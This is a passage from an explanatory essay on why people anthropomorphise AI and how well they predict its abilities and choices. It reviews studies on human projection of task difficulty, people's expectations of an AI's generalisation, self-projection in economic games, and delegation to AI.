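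If so, the higher ratings are not predictions. A participant who rated the computer kindly when answering on that same computer may not have expected it to do better next time. The same habit could affect research on trust, since users may report more trust in a chatbot when they answer through the chatbot itself than when they fill out a paper form.

The effect may also have faded, at least for ordinary computers. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, Heyselaar (2023) directly replicated the original politeness study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. She suggests that the theory may hold only for new kinds of technology. Her result is evidence against the idea that any talking machine triggers a fixed reflex in people. It is consistent with a habit that people drop once they have enough experience of a machine.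 But many things besides familiarity changed in the thirty years between the studies, and the replication didn't test chatbots, which are much newer to most people and far better at conversation.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

The Stanford experiments do little to explain why the same person will scold a printer one day and treat it as a machine the next. In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors that make anthropomorphism more or less likely.

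The first factor is accessible knowledge about humans. People know more about themselves and other people than about almost anything else, and they learn it earlier, so they start from it when they meet something unfamiliar. They correct this first guess if they have other knowledge and a reason to make the effort. Weizenbaum's argument about analogy is similar but doesn't allow for this correction. The second factor is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance. Someone whose computer keeps crashing has a stronger motive to work out what it "wants" than someone whose computer runs smoothly. The third factor is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more likely to see a mind in a pet or a gadget.

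The second factor makes anthropomorphism an attempt at prediction, which can fail. Suppose an office worker decides that the printer "hates being rushed" and starts sending it ten pages at a time. She is predicting that small batches will jam less often than large ones, and anyone can check this by counting jams. Her prediction may be good even if it is silly to say that the printer hates anything. Guthrie's theory doesn't offer such a test, because it holds that seeing a mind is useful even if it is usually a mistake, as long as the mistakes do little harm.

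People may not run the test themselves, however, because anthropomorphism can satisfy the wish to predict without improving predictions. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, found that people anthropomorphised things more when those things seemed unpredictable and when the researchers gave people an incentive to master them. In a final study, thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This is a rise in confidence, and if accuracy doesn't rise with it, users who were well calibrated will become overconfident.

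The wish for company, by contrast, can be satisfied without accurate predictions. A lonely user who talks to a program every evening may get the company she wants even if she is wrong about what it will do, so a failed prediction gives her little reason to stop.

### A false belief, a habit of speech or a social reflex

Researchers use "the ELIZA effect" for at least three different things, each with different consequences for calibration. An example from Weizenbaum's 1966 paper helps distinguish them. A man says he isn't married and later speaks of his wife. Weizenbaum hoped an improved program would infer that the man was widowed or divorced, but the existing one discarded nearly everything users typed. Users of the existing program could be asked how likely it was to connect the two statements.

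A user who wrongly thinks that the program understands her will be overconfident in her predictions about it whenever a task calls for understanding. Explaining how the program works should help her. Weizenbaum opened his paper by saying that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains it.

Another user says that the program "wants to know about my family", but this is only a habit of speech, as it is for the owner of the slow watch in Shanahan's example. When asked, she'll say that the program has no chance of noticing. Her answer is well calibrated, but a researcher who took her words literally would wrongly conclude that she had misjudged the program.

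Someone with a social reflex will also give a low estimate if asked, but she may still thank the program, soften her criticism of it, or feel rude checking what it has told her. Her predictions about the program are sound, but she may rely on it when she shouldn't. Explaining the program to her would do little good, because she already understands it.

Nobody seems to have asked Weizenbaum's secretary such a question. She knew that ELIZA was a machine, so she may have had no false belief at all. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, observed in *The Second Self* (1984) that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse ELIZA, to keep up the illusion. They had to know roughly which questions the program would fail on, so they were predicting it rather well while treating it as a conversational partner.

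### What users of language models show

Some users of language models do hold beliefs about the models' minds. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT was capable of subjective experience, and about two-thirds allowed at least some possibility. Habit of speech is unlikely to explain answers to so direct a question. But the two-thirds includes anyone who chose a point just above "clearly not" on the scale, and believing that ChatGPT has experiences doesn't by itself imply any prediction about what it will do.

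Rao and colleagues looked for a response that people might not report. Fifty-nine Mandarin speakers read short dialogues while the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. In one, someone says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You eat so healthily". The researchers had scripted all the replies, but half the participants believed they came from another human and half believed they came from an AI companion. Afterwards, participants said whether each mismatched reply was ironic, a misunderstanding, polite or something else.

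Participants called the same replies ironic significantly less often when they thought an AI had produced them. A brain response that the researchers associate with working out a speaker's real intention was also weaker. The researchers conclude that people take only a "partial" intentional stance towards AI. This differs slightly from Dennett's use of the term, since a participant who thinks the AI misunderstood the remark about chicken still credits it with a mistaken belief. Even so, if people were responding by an automatic reflex that ignored what they knew about the speaker, both groups should have read the replies the same way. However, the participants were reading other people's conversations and might respond more socially in their own.

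The researchers wrote the replies, so there was no fact about what the AI meant, and the experiment can't show whether participants were right to expect less of it. Rao and colleagues review earlier recordings of brain activity, which suggest that people have more specific expectations. Readers' brains reacted less strongly to a nonsensical statement when they thought it came from a language model rather than a human, but more strongly to a grammatical mistake. The researchers interpret this to mean that people expect a language model to be unreliable about facts and precise about grammar. That is a fair prediction of how a chatbot will behave, though it describes few human speakers.

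## Predicting which tasks an AI can do

Most people know much more about which tasks other people find hard than about which tasks a language model will fail. Someone deciding whether to give a chatbot a tax form may therefore judge its chances by how hard the form would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, which means assuming that what predicts human performance, such as how hard a task is for people, also predicts an AI's.

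*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people also project human preferences onto AI, but human projection here concerns ability and doesn't require believing that the AI has feelings. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a mere machine may still expect it to do worse at long division than at addition.

### What one success or failure seems to show

Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 15%. Before seeing any of the pupil's work, the teacher should estimate a 37.5% chance that the pupil will solve a hard problem, which is the average of 60% and 15%.

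The pupil then fails an easy problem. Strong pupils do this 2% of the time and weak pupils 20%, so the chance that this pupil is strong drops from one in two to one in eleven. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| What the teacher has seen | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance of solving a hard problem next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 37.5% |
| Failed an easy problem | 9% | 19% |
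| Failed a hard problem | 32% | 29% |
| Solved an easy problem | 55% | 40% |
| Solved a hard problem | 80% | 51% |

Failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Solving an easy problem or failing a hard one is weaker evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux, economists at Harvard when they wrote the paper, call this reasoning the Ability Model. They took it from the theory that testing agencies use to score standardised exams, and it works well for judging people.

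Human projection consists of applying the same model to an AI while using human difficulty in place of the AI's own. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who do this only in part:

perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × actual AI difficulty

Here *λ* is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who goes entirely by what people find hard.

If an AI fails a fifth of all problems, however hard people find them, then a success or failure on a simple sum means the same as one on a calculus problem. A user who projects human difficulty onto the AI will lose too much confidence when it fails the sum and gain too much when it solves the calculus problem.

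### Beliefs about 414 maths problems

In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT's accuracy barely depended on how hard a problem was for people. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to adults recruited online. They measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and the average adult answered 67% correctly. The adults solved about 95% of the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% of the hardest tenth, but ChatGPT got roughly a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty.

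The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, participants' confidence in a person fell by 6.5 points and their confidence in ChatGPT fell by 3.2. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, but these estimates should have been about the same.

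Participants estimated ChatGPT's success rate at 80% on average, close to the true rate of 82%. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, and they could barely tell which problems it would get right. Their estimates about ChatGPT explained 0.2% of the variation in its results, while their estimates about people explained 39% of the variation in people's results. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers compared the estimates about people with the share who solved each problem, and the estimates about ChatGPT with a single right or wrong answer, which is noisier. But how hard each problem was for people also explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, so judging that difficulty perfectly wouldn't have helped.

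The slope may be smaller for ChatGPT because people already rely about half as much on human difficulty when they judge an AI, or because they thought ChatGPT was better at maths. Someone who expects high scores on every problem has less room to lower her estimates on hard ones. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found that the slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. People may therefore project human difficulty onto an AI about as much as onto a very able person.

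Next, the researchers showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to reconsider their estimate for a different, hard problem. They reacted much as the teacher would. In the researchers' regression, a success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

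Whether these reactions were mistakes depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4, whose success rate hardly varied with how hard a task was for humans, and Google's Bard, whose success rate fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty. Participants expected almost the same slope from ChatGPT. If they had made the same predictions about Bard, their estimates would have been too high overall but would have fallen at about the right rate. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias because a user who knows little about an AI needs some initial assumption, and learning about it one task at a time could take a very long time.

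### A named AI and a "black box"

A user who projects may keep making the same mistake even with plenty of experience. For example, a manager can give easy and hard work to either people or an AI. She sees the AI beat people at the hard work and concludes that it has more ability, so she expects it to beat them at the easy work too and gives it everything. If its results disappoint her, she concludes that it has less ability than people and stops using it, so she sees no more results that could change her mind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a manager who projects fully never settles on giving the AI only one kind of work, even when that would be best.

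The researchers predicted that people would make fewer all-or-nothing choices if the AI seemed less human. To test this, they described the same AI in two ways. One group of 59 people met an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. The instructions used the active voice to describe what Morgan did. Another group of 58 met a "black box", and their instructions used the passive voice and made no reference to anything human. Neither description presented the AI as a companion.

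Participants in both groups saw 60 maths problems, half from a set people find easy and half from a set they find hard. They gave each problem to either a person or the AI and learned whether their choice had solved it. At the end, for a larger bonus, they decided who would do ten more problems from each set. People solve 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best decision was to give the easy set to people and the hard set to the AI.

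| Final decision | Easy set | Hard set | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy set, AI the hard set | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI does the easy set, people the hard set | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to choose the best split (55%, compared with 73%). Presenting the AI as more human therefore led people to rely on it where they shouldn't have.

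Giving every problem to the AI lowered a person's expected success by only 6 percentage points, or 1.2 problems out of 20, compared with the best split. The black-box description kept some people from doing this, but even if all of them chose the best split instead, the group's average success would rise by only about one point. Giving every problem to people would lower expected success by 21.5 points, so a description that put even a few users off AI altogether could cancel the benefit. The experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem because the researchers had chosen success rates that made over-adoption the most likely mistake.

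The black-box group made better decisions than the Morgan group, but its estimate of how the AI did on the easy set was no more accurate. By the end, the Morgan group thought the AI solved 71% of the easy set and the black-box group thought 61%. The true figure was 66%, so the two groups were equally far off, in opposite directions. Both also underestimated people, putting them at around 70% on the easy set instead of 78%. The Morgan group therefore saw almost no difference between people and the AI on easy problems. The black-box group correctly thought people were better, because it had underestimated both.

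The black-box description lowered people's expectations before they saw any of the 60 results. That group expected the AI to solve 75% of the easy set and 63% of the hard set, compared with 89% and 79% in the Morgan group. The difference in over-adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for these expectations, so lower expectations probably don't explain all of it. They also found more direct evidence of weaker projection. In an earlier round of the experiment, people who thought Morgan was good at easy problems tended to think it was good at hard ones too. This link was weaker for the black box and had almost disappeared by the end.

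That earlier round was larger, with 150 people in the Morgan group and 159 in the black-box group, but its results were less clear. Fewer people in the black-box group gave everything to the AI, but they were no more likely to choose the best split. Many participants had misjudged which set people found harder, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second round. The change was sensible, but they made it after seeing the first results. The improvement from 55% to 73% is based on 117 people and is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

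The name, logo, typing effect and grammar all changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The label "black box" may also have had its own effect, since it warns people that they don't know how the AI works. Calling the AI "the program" would have removed the human touches without adding that warning.

The answers also came from GPT-3.5, which failed as often on easy problems as on hard ones. If an AI failed more often on problems that humans find hard, people could predict its performance less well by projecting human difficulty onto it less.

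### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

Human projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question worded most like the parent's and displays its answer, which the website's staff have already checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question.

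One parent asked the chatbot Dewey which car seat was best to buy and got advice on brands of baby food. Another asked almost the same question and got advice on where in the car to install the seat. Neither answer helped, but a person in a hurry might have given the installation advice by mistake, while hardly anyone would have answered with baby food.

The researchers found five such pairs and showed examples to 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each participant saw three good answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the stranger ones from each pair for 454 participants and the more understandable ones for the other 451.

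Both groups lost confidence that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the strange mistakes. Their trust also fell 75% more. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them (about 6 people) used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15).

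Both groups judged the same chatbot, and parents rated a large majority of its answers as very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the strange mistakes caused undertrust. Participants may have reacted partly to a difference in usefulness, since raters had found the strange answer slightly less useful than the understandable one in all five pairs. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and the effect on people's choices remained after the researchers controlled for usefulness.

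A user who took the design stance would have treated the two mistakes alike. If a program matches wording, it could confuse "best car seat" with "best baby food brand" because both contain "best", or with "where to install a car seat" because both contain "car seat". Neither mistake shows how well the program handles other questions. But someone who thinks of Dewey as a librarian would take the baby-food answer as a sign that it doesn't understand English.

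In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could account for this in training by giving more weight to the mistakes that damage trust most. If the AI then stopped failing at things people find easy, users' expectations would fit it better. But if training only made its wrong answers look more reasonable, users would lose a clue that something had gone wrong, and the mistakes would be as hard to spot as the incorrect snake-plant advice.

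### Why a stronger model can do worse on the work people give it

People also have to guess how far an AI's success in one subject carries over to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use for this the human generalization function. It describes how a person who has seen an AI's answer to one question updates their estimate of the chance that the AI will answer another correctly.

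Researchers collected 18,972 examples of people predicting a language model's performance, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, physics, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

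When people did change their minds, they did so in patterns that a small language model could learn. The model predicted which pairs of questions would change people's minds, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. It also predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on people's confidence on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would have more. This difference between correct and wrong answers fits the Ability Model.

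Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how these habits can make a stronger model less useful. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B can do everything that A can and more. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind:

- After trying A, she correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic. She gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 correct answers.
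- After trying B, she concludes that it can do all mathematics. She gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

She gets correct answers on 67% of the tasks she gives B and 100% of those she gives A. But she still gets twice as many correct answers from B, so B is the better choice unless a wrong answer does her more harm than a correct one does her good.

Real models can answer one question correctly and fail a closely related one. Meta's Llama 2 worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It also answered a question about Hume's theory of morality correctly but couldn't tell which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. *Capturing Humans' Mental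 Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models, scoring each on how well people's expectations matched its answers. When a wrong answer counted the same as a correct one, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca did worst, at 0.466. They also scored the models for a cautious user who gives a model a question only when she is at least 99% sure it will answer correctly. In that case a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a correct one, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392.

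This reversal is weaker evidence than the calculus example might suggest. With a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the questions that a model gets wrong, and they doubted GPT-4's failures only slightly less than Alpaca's. The researchers also used 500 sampled pairs of questions and took people's beliefs from the small language model's predictions, so the narrow gap could be due to chance. Still, the scores show that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than those of much weaker models.

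### Whether human difficulty now predicts AI failure

Dreyfuss and Raux found that how hard a task is for humans predicted almost nothing about ChatGPT's results in 2023. In several newer studies, human difficulty predicts AI performance better, at least on reasoning and exam problems.

In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used 339 maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. The error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy when the models answered without extended reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length first. These figures are higher than the 0.2% for ChatGPT partly because averaging over many models removes noise that affects any single one. Still, someone who expected these models to do worse on the problems students found harder would generally have been right.

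The link was stronger in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. Human and model accuracy correlated at 0.67 across the problems. People solved 85% of the problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 49% of those that at least three-quarters got wrong.

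Whether an AI struggles where people do can depend on the kind of model as well as the task. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on code deliberately made hard to read. Small models trained to reason tended to fail where people failed, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, but models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions showed almost no such pattern.

Even with a fairly strong average link between what people and models find hard, models can fail where no one would expect a person to. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of people found the word "loll", but models missed it 98% of the time. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, though the researchers measured the two kinds of agreement somewhat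 differently. For puzzles like these, people may predict a model's mistakes better from another model's mistakes than from their own.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined results from studies of AI marking short answers, found no reliable link between how difficult the marking was for humans and how well the AI did it. It measured human difficulty by how much human markers agreed with each other, not by how often they made mistakes. Markers tend to disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking guide is vague, whereas things like children's spelling can cause a model to make errors. The paper advises against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

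As models improve, human difficulty may also become less useful for predicting their mistakes, because there are fewer to predict. With extended reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4% of the 339 Korean exam problems, failing about two. A user who gave it a 99% chance on every problem would have been almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the problems. Among models that make more mistakes, Park and colleagues found some with nearly the same score but very different failures. One failed mostly where students failed, while another solved the hardest problems but failed some easy ones.

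Many current models show users how long they spend reasoning, but a long pause may mainly indicate that a person would find the problem hard, which the user could often have judged for herself. Park and colleagues found that models wrote more on problems that students found harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasoned for longer, the length of its reasoning increasingly followed how hard people found a problem and not how likely the model was to fail. A user who reads a long pause as a sign of doubt, as she might with a person, may therefore misjudge whether the model will fail.

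Experience with one model may not carry over to another either. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions like the one in its title, which is easy to get wrong by forgetting that the car has to get there too. The models with the most similar failures were all weaker ones with downloadable weights. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five pairs with the least similar failures, so knowing where another model went wrong would have been little help in predicting Opus's mistakes.

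## Predicting what an AI will choose

Many of the decisions people hand to an AI, unlike maths problems, have no right answer. How much of a bonus to share with a stranger, or how much to bet at good odds, depends on what the person deciding wants. To predict an AI's choice here, a user has to work out what it will favour, which is a different problem from judging whether a task is too hard for it.

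*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, by the economists Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia, tests how well people predict an AI's choices. In January 2025 the researchers paid 300 Americans to make choices in nine problems about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. They then told the participants that a chatbot had faced the same problems thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and showed them the instructions it had received. Participants predicted the chatbot's average choice in each problem and earned ten cents for every prediction that came within 10%. They didn't know that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

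### How close the predictions came

One of the problems was a dictator game, in which a player receives 100 tokens and decides how many to give to a stranger. Participants gave away 27.27 tokens on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.68, but it gave 48.94.

To score such predictions, the researchers used a measure they call relative prediction accuracy:

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

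Here *P* is people's average prediction, *Y* is the AI's average choice and *X* is people's own average choice. The score is 1 if the prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 if it matches people's own choice, and 0.5 if it is halfway between. In the dictator game, the prediction was 17.26 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.41 from people's own. Dividing 17.26 by the total of 21.67 gives 0.80, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.20.

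That was the best score of the nine. The lowest was 0.08, and the table shows seven of the problems.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance to triple them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
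| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The score does not account for direction. In the bet with a 35% chance, people expected the chatbot to bet more than they had, but it bet far less. In the other eight problems, the average prediction differed from people's own average in the right direction, but by much too little.

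GPT-4o was far less cooperative than people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player gets 80 tokens if both cooperate and 70 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 60 and the other gets 90. A player who cooperated and expected GPT-4o to do the same 51% of the time would anticipate about 70 tokens a game but get about 62.

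### Self-projection

Participants tended to expect GPT-4o to choose roughly as they had, which is called self-projection. Generous and stingy participants therefore tended to make different predictions, even though they were all predicting the same number, GPT-4o's average choice. If they had all been making the same mistake about AI, their predictions should have been similar.

To measure this self-projection, He, Shorrer and Xia calculated a coefficient for how much participants' predictions rose with their own choices. A coefficient of 0 would mean no self-projection, and 1 would mean that predictions rose by one token for each extra token the participant gave away. The coefficient was highest, at 0.49, in the dictator game with doubled gifts. In the ordinary 100-token game it was 0.35, so someone who gave away half the tokens predicted about 17 more from the chatbot than someone who gave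 nothing. It was lowest, at 0.15, in the prisoner's dilemma, where people who cooperated expected 15 percentage points more cooperation from the chatbot than people who didn't.

To test whether participants were just re-entering their own remembered answers, the researchers included a tenth problem, a dictator game with 200 tokens, which participants predicted without having played it. People's choices in the other dictator games explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in the two betting problems explained less than 4%. Participants seem to have expected the chatbot to be as generous as they were, and not just to have repeated a number they remembered.

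Self-projection is separate from the error that the scores measure. If an AI gave away exactly what the average person does, people's average prediction could be perfect even though the most generous people predicted too much and the least generous too little. Self-projection can also be a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea how a chatbot shares money, because she at least knows from her own choice what one human would do.

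People also project their own choices onto other people. In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other participants instead of a chatbot's. Self-projection was about as strong as before. Averaged over the nine problems, the coefficients for AI were 0.87 times those for people. But the predictions were much more accurate than those about the chatbot. Participants expected others to give away 23.9 of 100 tokens and to cooperate 56% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The true figures were 20.1 tokens and 55%.

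The same habit can produce such different results because the average guess is close to what people actually do, which makes it a good prediction of people but a poor one of an AI that behaves differently. Generous people guess too high and stingy people guess too low, so their errors largely cancel out in the average.

People who used AI at least two days a week didn't predict GPT-4o's choices any more accurately than the rest, and neither did people who paid for a subscription. Neither group projected significantly less, either. This may be because a person can use a chatbot every day to write emails without ever seeing how it would divide 100 tokens. The 11% of participants who copied text from the web page had errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them had asked a chatbot.

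### Whether people were treating the chatbot as a person

The experiment included no instruction to see the chatbot as a person or a partner, so the results can't show how a relational framing affects predictions. They show what people expect by default, and participants could have formed that expectation in several ways. Some may have imagined a human-like character with human tastes. Others may have taken the design stance, reasoning that if a chatbot acts for a human user, the company would build it to choose what humans usually want. A third group may have had no view of the chatbot and fallen back on their own answers.

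The closest thing to a test is a survey question at the end of the study. Participants who agreed that AI decisions are on average similar to human ones made errors about 8% smaller when predicting GPT-4o, and they didn't project significantly more than other people. If seeing AI as similar to humans caused the errors, theirs should have been larger. But this is a correlation among people who already held these opinions, and it was weaker for the smaller models the researchers checked. A proper test would randomly assign people to read a description of the chatbot as a person, a tool or a machine, and then compare their predictions.

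It also matters which AI people had in mind. He, Shorrer and Xia put the same problems to three other models and got very different choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro never. Out of 100 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. Someone who knew how much models vary, but not which one she was predicting, might reasonably have guessed 51% cooperation too. Even so, across the four models and nine problems, people's predictions were closer to human choices than to the AI's in 31 of 36 cases.

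All four models are now old, and the researchers made GPT-4o answer without reasoning first. Current models may match people's expectations better or worse. Self-projection is more likely to persist, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about any model that gives everyone the same answer.

### Handing over too many decisions

A user who overestimates how closely an AI's preferences match her own will hand it decisions she should have kept. He, Shorrer and Xia prove that a better-aligned AI can leave such a user worse off.

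Suppose a donor gives to many charities. Her gifts are typically $10 away from the amount she would choose if she studied each charity properly, but she doesn't think that is worth an evening per charity. She could also let an AI decide. She knows the AI makes mistakes, but she thinks its gifts are only half as far from the amount she would choose after studying as they really are.

- The old AI's gifts are $21 off. She thinks they are $10.50 off, so she sticks with her usual gift and is $10 off.
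- The new AI's gifts are $19 off. She thinks they are $9.50 off, so she lets it decide and is $19 off.

The AI improved by $2, but her gifts got $9 worse. A donor who judged both AIs correctly would have used neither. Letting the AI decide would become the right choice if it improved enough that its gifts were less than $10 off.

Self-projection can lead to a similar result. Two donors might want to give $19 and $21 more than the average donor, whose preferences the AI always follows. If each thinks the AI shares half of her extra generosity, they will expect its gifts to be $9.50 and $10.50 too small. If their own decisions would be $10 off, the first donor will hand hers over to the AI and end up $19 off, while the second will keep hers and stay $10 off. The donor with the more unusual tastes does better because she expects the AI's error to be larger than her own.

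These results describe imaginary users, since the experiment didn't let anyone hand over a decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) supports the assumption behind them, finding that participants' belief in an AI's accuracy best predicted whether they handed it a decision.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) let people hand over real choices to a newer model. The 267 participants each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions explaining their preferences. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a participant's choices, and another saw only the instructions. Each copy then tried to choose as the participant would in 13 new problems. The copy that saw the choices matched participants 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy that read the instructions and 65% for a copy that knew nothing about the participant.

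Participants had to pick one of the two copies to choose lotteries for them. When one copy did better, 56% of participants had picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. 82% picked the copy that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Those who preferred written instructions expected them to work better, but on average their choices were the better guide. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

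The mistake had little effect, since the copies differed by less than half a lottery out of 13 on average. With so few problems, which copy did better must also have depended on luck for many participants, so even someone who understood both copies perfectly would sometimes have seemed to choose wrongly. Still, participants expected a much larger difference than there was.

An AI that has seen a user's past choices should resemble her more than GPT-4o resembled the participants in the earlier experiment, so projecting her own choices onto it would be less of a mistake. The gain looks modest so far. Knowing 13 of a person's choices raised Claude's match rate from 65% to 74%, and it still matched only 69% on the harder lotteries.

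A user's preferences can also be hard to identify. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design AI agents to represent their views on home energy use. Participants endorsed an agent's views as their own even when it expressed them in clearly different terms. The researchers point out that many people have no settled views on the subject. Someone who accepts an agent's opinion because she has no settled view may mistake a preference the agent gave her for one it predicted.

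### What people expect from an AI opponent

When people play against an AI, they may expect it to be cleverer than a human opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44, and so on down to zero, which is what perfectly rational players would pick.

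The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who picked zero against the AIs, six said the AIs would reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate by picking the same number and sharing the prize. The evidence that students generally pick lower numbers against AIs is weak, because everyone played the AIs last and may have understood the game better by then. When the researchers left out the session in which the matching game against humans came first, the difference in average choices was no longer significant.

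The students who assumed a fully rational opponent had taken Dennett's intentional stance. Their prediction was wrong, because both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50. The mistake did not hurt their results, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50. Winning the game is therefore weak evidence that a player predicted the opponent well.

The participants in He, Shorrer and Xia's experiment made the opposite mistake in a version of the same game with many more players. They expected the chatbot to guess about 49, but GPT-4o guessed 24. Their prediction would have been almost exactly right for the two older models. The students who expected low numbers would have been closer to GPT-4o's guess.

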